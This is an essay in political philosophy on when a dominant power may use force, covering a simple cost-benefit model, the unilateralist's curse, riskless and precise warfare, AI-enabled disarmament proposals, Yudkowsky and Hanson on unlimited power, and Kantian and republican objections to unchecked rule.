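These tests can rule out an option, but they don't show how the best amount of force changes with the circumstances. A simple model does. Let *f* be the amount of force, and suppose that it prevents harm worth 100(1 − e^(−*f*)), where e is about 2.718. The first unit prevents 63 and the second only 23, since planners attack the most important targets first. Each unit also has a collateral cost of *c*. The net benefit is

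100(1 − e^(−*f*)) − *cf*.

More force is worthwhile as long as the harm each extra unit prevents, 100e^(−*f*), is greater than the harm it causes, *c*. The best amount of force is ln(100/*c*), or zero if *c* is 100 or more. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure a war in these units.

| Collateral cost per unit | Best amount of force | Harm prevented | Total collateral cost | Net benefit |
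|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.61 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the hegemon thinks these three costs are equally likely and must choose one amount of force. The average cost is about 63.3, so the best choice is ln(100/63.3), or about 0.46. This is well below 0.77, the average of the three amounts in the table, because using too much force can do more damage than using too little. If the hegemon uses 1.61 and the cost turns out to be 120, it does 113 more harm than it prevents. If it uses none and the cost turns out to be 20, it misses a net benefit of only 48.

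The expected net benefit of using force at a level of 0.46 is about 8. If the hegemon could learn the true cost before choosing, the expected net benefit would rise to about 21. The information is therefore worth about 13, more than the force is worth without it. This is a good reason to work hard for inspectors' access before bombing.

Waiting for information may allow some of the harm to happen. If the hegemon can strike only once, either now or after learning the true cost, waiting is still better unless it lets about 35% of the harm happen first. There is a further asymmetry if the harm can't be undone, as when people die, because a hegemon can usually add force later but can't take back what it has used.

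Peaceful means also reduce the best amount of force. If a settlement would prevent 60 of the 100 units of harm, force could prevent only the other 40. At a cost of 20 per unit of force, the best amount then falls from 1.61 units to 0.69. At a cost of 50 per unit, it falls to zero.

The danger of escalation adds to the expected harm from each unit of force. Suppose each unit brings a 1% chance of a wider war that would do 2,000 units of harm. This raises *c* by 20, so if *c* was 50, it becomes 70 and the best amount of force falls from 0.69 to 0.36. If the chance of a wider war is 5% per unit, the best amount is zero.

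A growing threat, by contrast, increases the best amount of force. If the harm to be prevented doubles to 200, the best amount rises from 0.69 to 1.39 at a cost of 50, and from zero to 0.51 at a cost of 120. So someone who expects much more dangerous weapons can reasonably favour more force than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

### Two ways to choose too much

A hegemon that overestimates the benefits of force will make the same mistake as one that sees a growing threat where there is none. Suppose it believes that it can prevent 200 units of harm when it can prevent only 100. If the cost per unit of force is 50, it will use twice as much force as it should, and the net benefit will fall from 15 to less than 6. If the cost is 120, it will fight when it should have done nothing, with a net loss of 21.

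Overconfidence and the habit of picking the most promising war both lead to this error. People who want a hegemon to fight for them may also mislead it. Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein passed on false reports about his weapons before 2003. Weak states have less of this problem because nobody expects them to fight on others' behalf.

The other error is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would be a good idea. If any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic person, who is likely to be wrong. The more people there are, the more likely this mistake becomes, even if they all mean well.

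The unilateralist's curse can affect even a single hegemon, because it has a succession of leaders, and a successor who would have kept the peace can't undo an earlier leader's decision to start a war. If an attack would be a mistake and each of five presidents independently has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that at least one of them orders it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the attack needed a majority of five independent judges with the same error rate, the chance would be less than 1%. That chance would be higher if the judges all relied on the same faulty intelligence.

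Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should deliberate together, defer to the group, or ask why nobody else has acted. On this advice, the United States should have treated French and German opposition to invading Iraq in 2003 as evidence about whether the war was wise, as well as an obstacle to it. The hegemon can have selfish reasons for going ahead, just as its allies can for refusing.

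Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because it lets a single mistaken government block a good intervention. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing it, the intervention fails 41% of the time. That would be a bad rule for responding to another genocide like Rwanda's. Majority approval is a reasonable compromise when there is time to seek it, but a hegemon can ignore the vote, so the rule prevents mistakes only if the hegemon is willing to be corrected.

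### When only one side can get hurt

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, and none of their crews died in combat. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. Campaigns like this led the legal scholar Paul Kahn to argue in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that the usual justification for killing in combat fails when one side faces no risk. Ordinarily, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, even those who have done nothing wrong, because each side endangers the other. Without that mutual risk, Kahn thinks, warfare must become policing, which needs different rules and institutions.

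Simpson (2015) applies the argument to a superpower whose enhanced soldiers fight an underdog that can't threaten them. The better the superpower becomes at protecting its own people, the less it can appeal to self-defence. If it has to behave like a police force, it can't shoot someone merely for wearing a uniform. It must have evidence that he is dangerous, arrest him if it can, and accept some risk to its own officers to protect bystanders.

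Kahn's argument overlooks the people whom an intervener protects. Serbian forces could hardly harm NATO's pilots, but they did kill Kosovo's Albanians. A police sniper who shoots a hostage-taker is in no danger, and nobody thinks this makes the shot wrong. So riskless force can be justified, but only against people who threaten somebody. This would allow an air strike on troops advancing on a village, but probably not one on conscripts in a barracks hundreds of kilometres away. A hegemon that almost nobody can hurt would therefore face a stricter limit than the ordinary rules of war.

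### Do precise weapons make force more frequent?

Precise weapons reduce the collateral damage from each strike. *The Paradox of Power* (2019), an article in the *Houston Law Review*, observes that liberal democracies now have far more destructive weapons than in the past but fight less devastating wars, even against much weaker enemies. But if force does less harm, a government may use more of it. *Ethics, Technology & War*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, warns that drones and cyber weapons could reduce collateral damage and still cause more conflict, because leaders would risk less politically by using them.

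In the model, this can happen even with a wise agent. If more precise weapons reduce the collateral harm per unit of force from 50 to 37, the best amount of force rises from 0.69 to 0.99, and total collateral harm rises slightly, from 35 to 37. Even if the harm per unit drops to 20, the total falls only to 32. The extra force is still worthwhile because it prevents more harm than it causes. So more frequent strikes aren't necessarily a sign of misuse, and more precise weapons don't guarantee that fewer innocent people die.

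Walzer fears that drones will be misused. He argues that they are tempting because they carry little military or political risk, and that the American government relaxed its rules for using them by presidential decision, without public debate. The Obama administration also cited low risk when it continued its campaign in Libya in 2011 without Congress's approval. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them, but the administration argued that the campaign didn't count as hostilities, partly because Americans were in so little danger.

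The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President Bush and 563 under President Obama, most of them by drones. This increase also seems to support Walzer, but Obama might have used aircraft or commandos for some of these attacks if he hadn't had drones, and nobody knows how many. The strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, although drones had not become any harder to use, so making force easier to use allows frequent strikes but doesn't make them inevitable.

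Others expect precise weapons to prevent larger wars. *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, a Federalist Society book review, describes the argument that states can show they are serious through limited, temporary attacks, which makes a negotiated settlement more likely. Some evidence supports a milder version of this argument. In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals, published in 2022 as *Wargame of Drones*, losing a drone led to less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike when he heard that it might kill 150 people. He said this would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

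That episode shows how losing a machine instead of a person can make it easier for both sides to stop. It doesn't show that precise attacks produce settlements, since the same two countries were at war seven years later. No study has measured how often governments would have used force without precise weapons, so the claim that these weapons make force more frequent is plausible but unproven.

### The case for some force

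The best argument for a hegemon's using force concerns dangers much greater than those the United States has faced in Iraq or Iran. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found how to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept such ordinary things from everyone, and somebody would eventually have destroyed a city.

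Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. At present, states can't reliably stop a small group from doing something terrible in secret, or stop each other from doing it openly, and a few people would use almost any weapon. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. If it is true, safety would require policing that could stop any individual and a world authority that could stop any state.

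The danger grows quickly with the number of people who have such a weapon. If each owner independently has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk that someone does is about 0.5% with five owners and over 99% with 5,000. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post about advanced AI, adds that defenders must guard against every kind of attack while attackers need only one that works. It concludes that some central authority has to control these weapons before they spread.

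A few terrorists could kill a large part of the population with an engineered disease without having to defeat an army, which one reply to the post said they could never do. The same reply made a better objection, that a central authority would abuse its power. It argued that ordinary people gained political influence because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. But it is hard to see how this argument could apply to an engineered disease, since it would kill ordinary people along with the powerful.

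A 2026 proposal describes how a dominant power might do the disarming. It assumes that AI will probably enable one country or coalition to overpower all the others within about 50 years. The winner should first form the broadest coalition it can and offer every country fair terms. Countries that gave up their most dangerous weapons would keep their sovereignty in other matters, and nuclear powers might get a larger share of the new wealth in return. AI systems would check that nobody was rebuilding the weapons, ideally while protecting privacy.

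The coalition would then disable the arsenals of any holdouts with as little harm as possible, perhaps by sending bee-sized drones to cut the wires of all their nuclear weapons at once. The proposal recommends this over relying on defence, because defence against engineered diseases might mean living in bunkers or injecting everyone with tiny machines. It describes the whole prospect as alarming, and an agreement between countries to pause AI development as better. It also recommends a long pause after the disarmament.

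The order of these steps fits necessity well, since force comes only after a generous offer has failed. Proportionality is harder to satisfy. If disarmament is only a contributing cause, as Hurka supposes in the case of Osirak, the coalition would have no right to attack a holdout that hadn't threatened anyone, unless some weapons are so dangerous that merely keeping them is enough to justify an attack. That is plausible for a disease that could kill a billion people, but less so for a small nuclear arsenal that has deterred invasion for decades without killing anyone.

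### Would limited force stay limited?

Disabling every weapon at once would be very hard. Suppose that a holdout has 200 warheads and the drones have a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the failures are independent, the drones have only a 13% chance of disabling all 200, and on average two warheads survive. A single warhead could destroy a city. To have a 90% chance of leaving none, the drones would need about a 99.95% chance of disabling each one.

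The generous offer makes this harder. The holdout learns from it that an attack will follow if it refuses, so it has reason to hide its warheads, put them on alert or fire first. A surprise attack would be more likely to succeed, but the hegemon would be skipping the peaceful step that made the plan defensible. Some governments would accept the offer because they expected to be attacked if they refused, so their disarmament would be coerced.

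People in a holdout state may also resist even if the coalition promises to harm nobody who submits. Hurka defends killing to protect a country's independence from an invader who makes that promise. He notes that conquest affects millions of people for many years, that the invader threatens to kill those who resist, and that people see their country as a kind of home. He says most Canadians would feel violated if the United States annexed Canada by force, even though the two cultures are similar. Disarmament takes away much less than annexation does, but people who see foreign machines dismantling their defences may not notice the difference.

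Even a successful attack might have to be repeated. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the Israeli raid pushed Saddam Hussein to replace a drifting programme with a secret and more determined one. After the Gulf War, American and British aircraft patrolled Iraqi skies for 12 years and inspectors searched for banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them by the end of 1991, but it couldn't convince the United States, which invaded in 2003. A power that wants to be sure nobody has a hidden weapon can always find a reason to look again. AI surveillance might settle such doubts more reliably, though it would have to cover every laboratory indefinitely.

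Success can also make a hegemon more ambitious. By the end of September 1950, American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of most of South Korea, as they had set out to do. They then advanced into the North, China entered the war, and the fighting continued until July 1953, ending close to the original border. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the 2011 intervention in Libya had begun as a limited effort to protect civilians and drifted into regime change. The Gulf War is a counterexample, since President Bush stopped once Iraq had left Kuwait. He had a precise aim set out in a United Nations mandate, and allies who might have left the coalition if he had gone further.

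A dominant coalition would have less reason to stop. Nobody could punish it for going too far, and new inventions would keep giving it more things it might want to ban. In the model, when each unit of force costs 50, the best amount is 0.69, but the net benefit falls to zero if the amount grows to 1.59. If the coalition expects its campaign to grow beyond 1.59, it shouldn't begin, even though stopping at 0.69 would have been worthwhile.

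## If force cost almost nothing, what reasons to refrain would remain?

In the simple model, the only limit on force is the collateral damage it does. If that damage falls from 50 to 0.01 per unit of force, the best amount of force rises from 0.69 to about 9.2, which prevents 99.99 of the 100 units of harm. An agent that judged force only by the damage it does would then have no reason to hold back.

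The rule for choosing between force and peaceful means gives a similar result. In the earlier example, force had a 90% chance of success and peaceful means had 70%. If force harmed nobody, it would be worth 90 and peaceful means 65. A moral objection to force would change the choice only if it counted for more than 25, a quarter of what the aim is worth. Many people with such objections would refuse to assign them a number.

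### Unlimited power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, considered the most extreme version of this idea. He expected that a machine able to improve itself very quickly could become overwhelmingly powerful, and by his account, Robin Hanson had accused him of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied by asking what Hanson would do with unlimited power so as *not* to take over the world. In this hypothetical, the power has no side effects, is perfectly precise, and isn't limited by the known laws of physics.

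Someone with this power has no need to crush his enemies, so Yudkowsky thinks he has no moral defence if he treats them with less than the utmost consideration. He also has no need to watch or restrain people to prevent rebellion, so if he does, he is just a tyrant who enjoys power. Under just war theory, harming an enemy would always fail the test of necessity, because a harmless alternative would always exist.

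But doing nothing is also a choice. Someone who could cure every disease but doesn't has decided that sick people will stay sick. Yudkowsky doesn't think such a person is guilty of every crime he could have prevented, since murderers are still responsible for their murders. He even approves of someone who does nothing for fear of destroying the world. But someone with unlimited power can't say he was unable to help. He can only argue that he shouldn't, which is harder to establish.

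In the exchange that followed with Yudkowsky, Hanson first answered a slightly different question. He imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that would make its first owner invincible. He said that if they couldn't agree on a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, choose some advisers and listen to them.

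Yudkowsky said this was still an evasion and asked what Hanson would advise someone else to do with the ring. Hanson answered, "No sudden moves." He said he couldn't say what careful thought would recommend, because if he already knew, he wouldn't need to think. He also doubted it was worth working out an answer before such an unlikely problem arose.

This is sensible advice when a mistake might be permanent, and someone with no rivals can safely wait. Other people may not be able to wait, though. As a reader pointed out, about 100 people die every minute, so about a million would die during a week of careful thought. Hanson's rule for taking the ring is more worrying. If all twelve people think they would use it best, at least eleven are wrong, but the rule gives all twelve a reason to grab it.

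### Rights and consent

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who picks the lock of your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves everything as he found it. You lose nothing and may never find out. He has still wronged you, because it was up to you who used your house.

Suppose a hegemon with harmless weapons puts a country's government to sleep for one night and has a new constitution in place by morning. Nobody is hurt, and the new constitution may be better than the old one. But if the citizens had a right to run their own affairs, the hegemon has wronged them.

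People can give up a right by consenting, and they can lose it by attacking others. A gunman firing into a crowd has no right to be left alone by the police. So rights against attack and coercion rule out force against people who threaten nobody, but they don't rule out all force. They also don't make it wrong to be a hegemon.

Philosophers disagree about how strict these rights are. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations by others, though he left open whether a catastrophe could be an exception. On a milder view, like Caplan's, a large enough benefit can justify violating a right. This disagreement matters more when force is harmless. On the milder view, putting an innocent government to sleep for one night to prevent a war would be easy to defend, because the wrong is so small compared with the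 benefit.

A right to rule is different from the ability to make people obey. One old theory is that rulers get this right from the consent of the people they govern. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people would better act on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. That theory suits a wise hegemon very well, at least on subjects such as vaccines or bank regulation. But Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

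A reader of Yudkowsky's question gave an example of this. One person finds a house that suits her perfectly and moves in, while another is happily looking for a house when the authorities force her into the same one. The reader thought humanity should choose its own future, even if a benevolent machine could reach the same decision three weeks sooner. At 100 deaths a minute, about three million people would die during that delay, and someone else replied that the freedom to choose wasn't worth nearly that many lives. He was probably right about that case, but few decisions about how to live involve so many deaths.

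In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant denies that superior wisdom gives anyone a right to command. He defines freedom as obeying no external laws except those to which one could have consented. He then imagines the most sublime mind possible short of God. If both he and this being do their duty, Kant sees no reason why it should always command and he should always have to obey.

"Could have consented" is a weak condition, though, because a hegemon could claim that any reasonable person would accept its plans. Kant wanted states to actually agree before they joined a world federation. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, explains why he treated states differently from individuals. He thought that people with no government could rightly force each other to form one, because even a bad state is better than none. But states already have laws, and a powerful state that forced them into a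 federation would set the terms and might destroy their citizens' existing rights.

Kleingeld doesn't think this danger was Kant's basic reason. If it had been, he would have let free republics force a dictatorship into their federation whenever this would make its people freer, and he didn't. The people may want to get rid of their despot without wanting to join that federation. Deciding for them is paternalistic, even when the intentions are good. She mentions revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as powers that tried and failed to impose their own idea of a republic or democracy on others.

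Kant's reason to refrain would remain, because it doesn't depend on what force costs. It rules out forcing countries into a union but not persuading them to join one, and Kleingeld argues that Kant continued to see a voluntary world republic as the ideal. His view is less convincing where people have no way to express their wishes, as when a dictator refuses to join without asking his subjects. A hegemon that removed him harmlessly and held a free vote the next day might respect their autonomy more than one that left him in power, but Kant's rule against forcibly interfering in another state's government would forbid removing him.

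### Power that nobody can check

The ancient Romans thought that a slave with a kind master was still a slave. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) builds a theory of freedom on this idea. In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. It interferes by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could sack his workers for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them say what they like, because they are speaking with his permission. People are free, on this view, if the law and other protections make them secure enough to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

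No country would be free in this sense if a hegemon could do anything to it at no cost. The expense of war gives small countries some protection, which they would mostly lose if force cost almost nothing. A wise hegemon might leave them alone, but they would still be unfree, like a slave with a kind master, because their safety would depend on its choice.

Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is discussing, thinks the more basic complaint is against being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes this view, a person is inferior only if people are aware of the inequality, for example because the stronger person uses or welcomes his power, or because the weaker one submits to it. Kolodny also thinks only individual human beings can be related in this way, so ranking a person below an organisation would be a category mistake. A hegemonic state might therefore dominate everyone without making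 anyone inferior in Kolodny's sense, although he accepts that being subject to an alien power can also be objectionable. Pettit's view fits a hegemon better. If a small country's survival depended on the mood of a foreign parliament, its citizens would have good reason to complain even if no foreigner looked down on them.

Pettit objects to unchecked power, so a powerful agent can satisfy him by becoming accountable. Laws, social norms and the fear of disgrace can all check power. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood considers how states could avoid dominating each other. Each could be strong enough to resist the others, or a common constitution could bind them all. He finds the first option, a balance of power, morally and practically unsatisfactory, and concludes that we should work towards a global state. An opponent of domination can therefore defend a supreme power, as long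 as it must answer to the people it governs.

But nobody outside a hegemon can hold it accountable. If it obeys a court only for as long as it likes, everyone still depends on its will. An effective check has to come from inside, which is possible in a state because some of its millions of people can refuse to cooperate. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because commanders wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A single ruler's army of obedient machines wouldn't refuse his orders. On Pettit's account, a state with divided powers could therefore become an acceptable hegemon, but a single unchecked ruler would dominate everyone even if he did nothing. He could avoid this by destroying his weapons, though somebody worse might then gain the same power.

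### Kant's objection to a universal monarchy

Kant thought that many independent states, despite the danger of war between them, were better than a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the rest. He predicted that the monarchy's laws would lose force as its territory grew, and that it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, connects this prediction to Kant's hope that public debate would gradually improve governments. In a world state, most public business would be so remote from people's lives that few would bother to discuss it. The ruler would also have no foreign rivals, so he would not be under pressure to leave people enough freedom to trade and produce, as ordinary rulers must to keep their countries from falling behind. In a supplement to his essay, Kant contrasts a despotic peace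 on "the graveyard of freedom", which rests on everyone's weakness, with a peace in which vigorous competitors balance each other.

Fang disagrees with Kleingeld, who thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. Kant knew that most states began in violence, and he judged whether a state was despotic by how its rulers governed, not by its history. Fang seems to be right about this passage, which describes what a universal monarchy turns into. But Kant could have held both objections. Kleingeld's would rule out a forced union even if the result was good, while Fang's counts against a single world power even if every country joined willingly.

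The objection Fang describes is a prediction, however, and may be wrong. India has more than a billion people and has held competitive elections for nearly all of its independent history, while plenty of small countries have had dictators. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government need not bring global tyranny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau a separate worry that creating such a government would do more harm than good. That worry would not apply if the government could be created without harm.

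According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante thought a universal monarch would remove the causes of war because such a ruler would already possess everything. But this argument only addresses greed, and Mann found that many rulers also fought for glory or because they enjoyed dominating people.

A wise hegemon might govern well without rivals to restrain it, but its successor might not. Kant says that no one ruled better than the emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet Domitian succeeded Titus and Commodus succeeded Marcus Aurelius. He thought a good constitution would have kept both successors out. Taylor argues in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought* that Kant supported enlightened absolute monarchs as part of a transition to self-government that they would begin themselves. By the same reasoning, he might have tolerated a wise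 hegemon that used its power to build institutions to replace it.

### Being wrong about what is good

A hegemon could have perfect weapons and still use them for the wrong ends. Aristotle was one of the wisest people of his time, yet he believed some people were slaves by nature. If he had used unlimited power to make his ideal city permanent, it would still have slaves today. Because he had no such power, later generations could decide he was wrong.

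People today are probably making moral mistakes too. An agent that is 95% likely to be right about each of 20 independent moral questions has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being right about all of them.

Such mistakes are much less dangerous if somebody can correct them. Suppose a hegemon has a plan for the world that would do 100 units of good if its values are right, which is 90% likely, and 1,000 units of harm if they are wrong. On average, the plan does 10 more units of harm than good. But if others could stop it after a tenth of the harm, it would do 80 more units of good than harm on average. So a hegemon that lets others overrule it can try plans that would otherwise be too dangerous.

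Unchecked power also makes mistakes harder to notice, because people who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear. Another reader of Yudkowsky's question suggested using unlimited power to change everyone's mind, so that they would be happy and approve of whatever the ruler did. Their approval would then be no evidence that he was doing the right thing.

A wise hegemon would handle its doubts better than Aristotle did, because it would know roughly how likely it was to be wrong. But an agent that is rightly 90% sure of its values still has a 10% chance of being wrong, which was enough to make the plan a bad one. If we stipulated that a wise agent is never wrong about values, it would have no reason to doubt itself, but other people would still need to find out whether an agent was wise in this sense.

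It would be very hard to tell whether a would-be hegemon is wise. Suppose that one in 100 is, and that 95% of the wise ones and 10% of the others would pass a test for wisdom. Of 10,000 candidates, 95 wise ones and 990 unwise ones would pass, so only about 9% of those who passed would be wise. A clever impostor would also prepare for the test.

Good behaviour before taking power is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky observed that a young revolutionary may honestly believe he will rule better than the corrupt old guard and still end up behaving like them. The hegemon can't rely on feeling wise either, because foolish rulers often feel wise too. It should therefore want others to be able to check it, and it shouldn't treat their resistance as proof that they are wicked or stupid.

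### The duty to stop atrocities

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that you ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins your clothes. If a hegemon could stop a massacre with no greater sacrifice, its refusal would be very hard to excuse. Kuperman's doubts about rescuing the Tutsi in 1994 were about time, troops and aircraft, and those doubts wouldn't apply to a hegemon with unlimited power. The difference between doing harm and allowing it wouldn't justify standing by either, since the rescue would harm nobody.

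Most of the other reasons for restraint are also weak here. The killers have no right to continue, and their victims would consent to a rescue. Concern about domination counts more against the militia than against a foreign power that stops it and leaves. Kant's rule against interference is harder to reconcile with a rescue. He says that the evils of a lawless state should serve as a warning to others. That may be a fair response to a bad constitution, but it doesn't help people who are about to be murdered. But he allows outsiders to help one side once a rebellion has split a state in two, and some of his followers argue that a government that massacres its own people isn't a state in his sense.

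In 2005 the members of the United Nations accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They agreed to take collective action through the Security Council when a government was clearly failing to protect its people. Requiring the Council's approval makes intervention accountable, but it also allows a veto to block it. If a hegemon could stop a genocide without harming anyone and the Council refused permission, the duty to rescue would seem more important than the vote. The hegemon could still publish its evidence, accept an independent review and leave afterwards.

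The limits of this duty are less clear. Murderers kill roughly 450,000 people a year, and a power that can stop a genocide at no cost could presumably stop them too. It could then prevent assaults, reckless driving and unhealthy habits. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred the Deranged, who wants to spend all day giving himself electric shocks. Ordinary laws might have to leave Fred alone because they can't protect everyone else's freedom without protecting his. A perfectly precise power could make an exception for him, so it would need a better reason to leave him alone, such as that his life is his own.

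The hegemon might reasonably limit itself to stopping people from violating others' basic rights, without managing the lives of those who threaten nobody. Even this could require it to watch everyone all the time.

### Control without violence

A society with some violent arrests may be freer than one where total surveillance has made them unnecessary. Total surveillance needn't involve violence, and it could prevent a great many murders. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, civilisation might not survive without it. But people behave differently when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after news of American mass surveillance broke in June 2013. Reading the articles was legal and nobody had threatened the readers, though something else may have contributed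 to the fall. If the watcher could also punish anyone at will, people would depend on its permission for everything they did. Police who break down a murderer's door use force openly, against one person, and a court can decide whether they were right.

Manipulation can also be worse than force. Persuasion is peaceful because it gives people reasons and leaves them to judge. Manipulation distorts their judgement, and Pettit counts it as interference. Suppose a hegemon wants a country to give up its army. It could seize the weapons harmlessly in one night, or it could flood the country with false news until the voters chose to disarm. People would know if their weapons had been seized and could demand them back, but deceived voters would think the decision was their own. Changing people's minds directly, so that they were happy to be disarmed, would remove even the possibility of a complaint.

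A hegemon could also buy what it wanted. Kant says that no state should acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people, not a piece of property. The sale of Louisiana was peaceful, but neither the United States nor France asked the people who lived there for their consent, including the Native Americans who owned much of the land. Kant was writing about independent states, but his reason also applies to the people of Louisiana, and he condemned Europeans for treating America as if it belonged to nobody.

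Surrender under an unspoken threat is harder to recognise. After losing two wars to the Soviet Union, Finland kept its democracy but took care not to offend its neighbour. In 1974 a Finnish publisher dropped *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's book about Soviet prison camps, apparently to avoid offending Moscow, which hadn't needed to threaten anyone. The Finnish translation came out in Sweden instead. The Finns were much better off than if they had fought a third war, but a bloodless outcome may still be unjust, and the people of a free country shouldn't have to let a foreign government decide what they can publish.

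A hegemon can show other countries that refusing it is safe, even though it can't make them forget its strength. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, and they did. When Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops overthrew its government within days. Both countries belonged to alliances that a superpower dominated, but only France could refuse safely. However, the United States had strong reasons to stay on good terms with France, so the French case is weak evidence of how a hegemon would treat a small country it didn't need.
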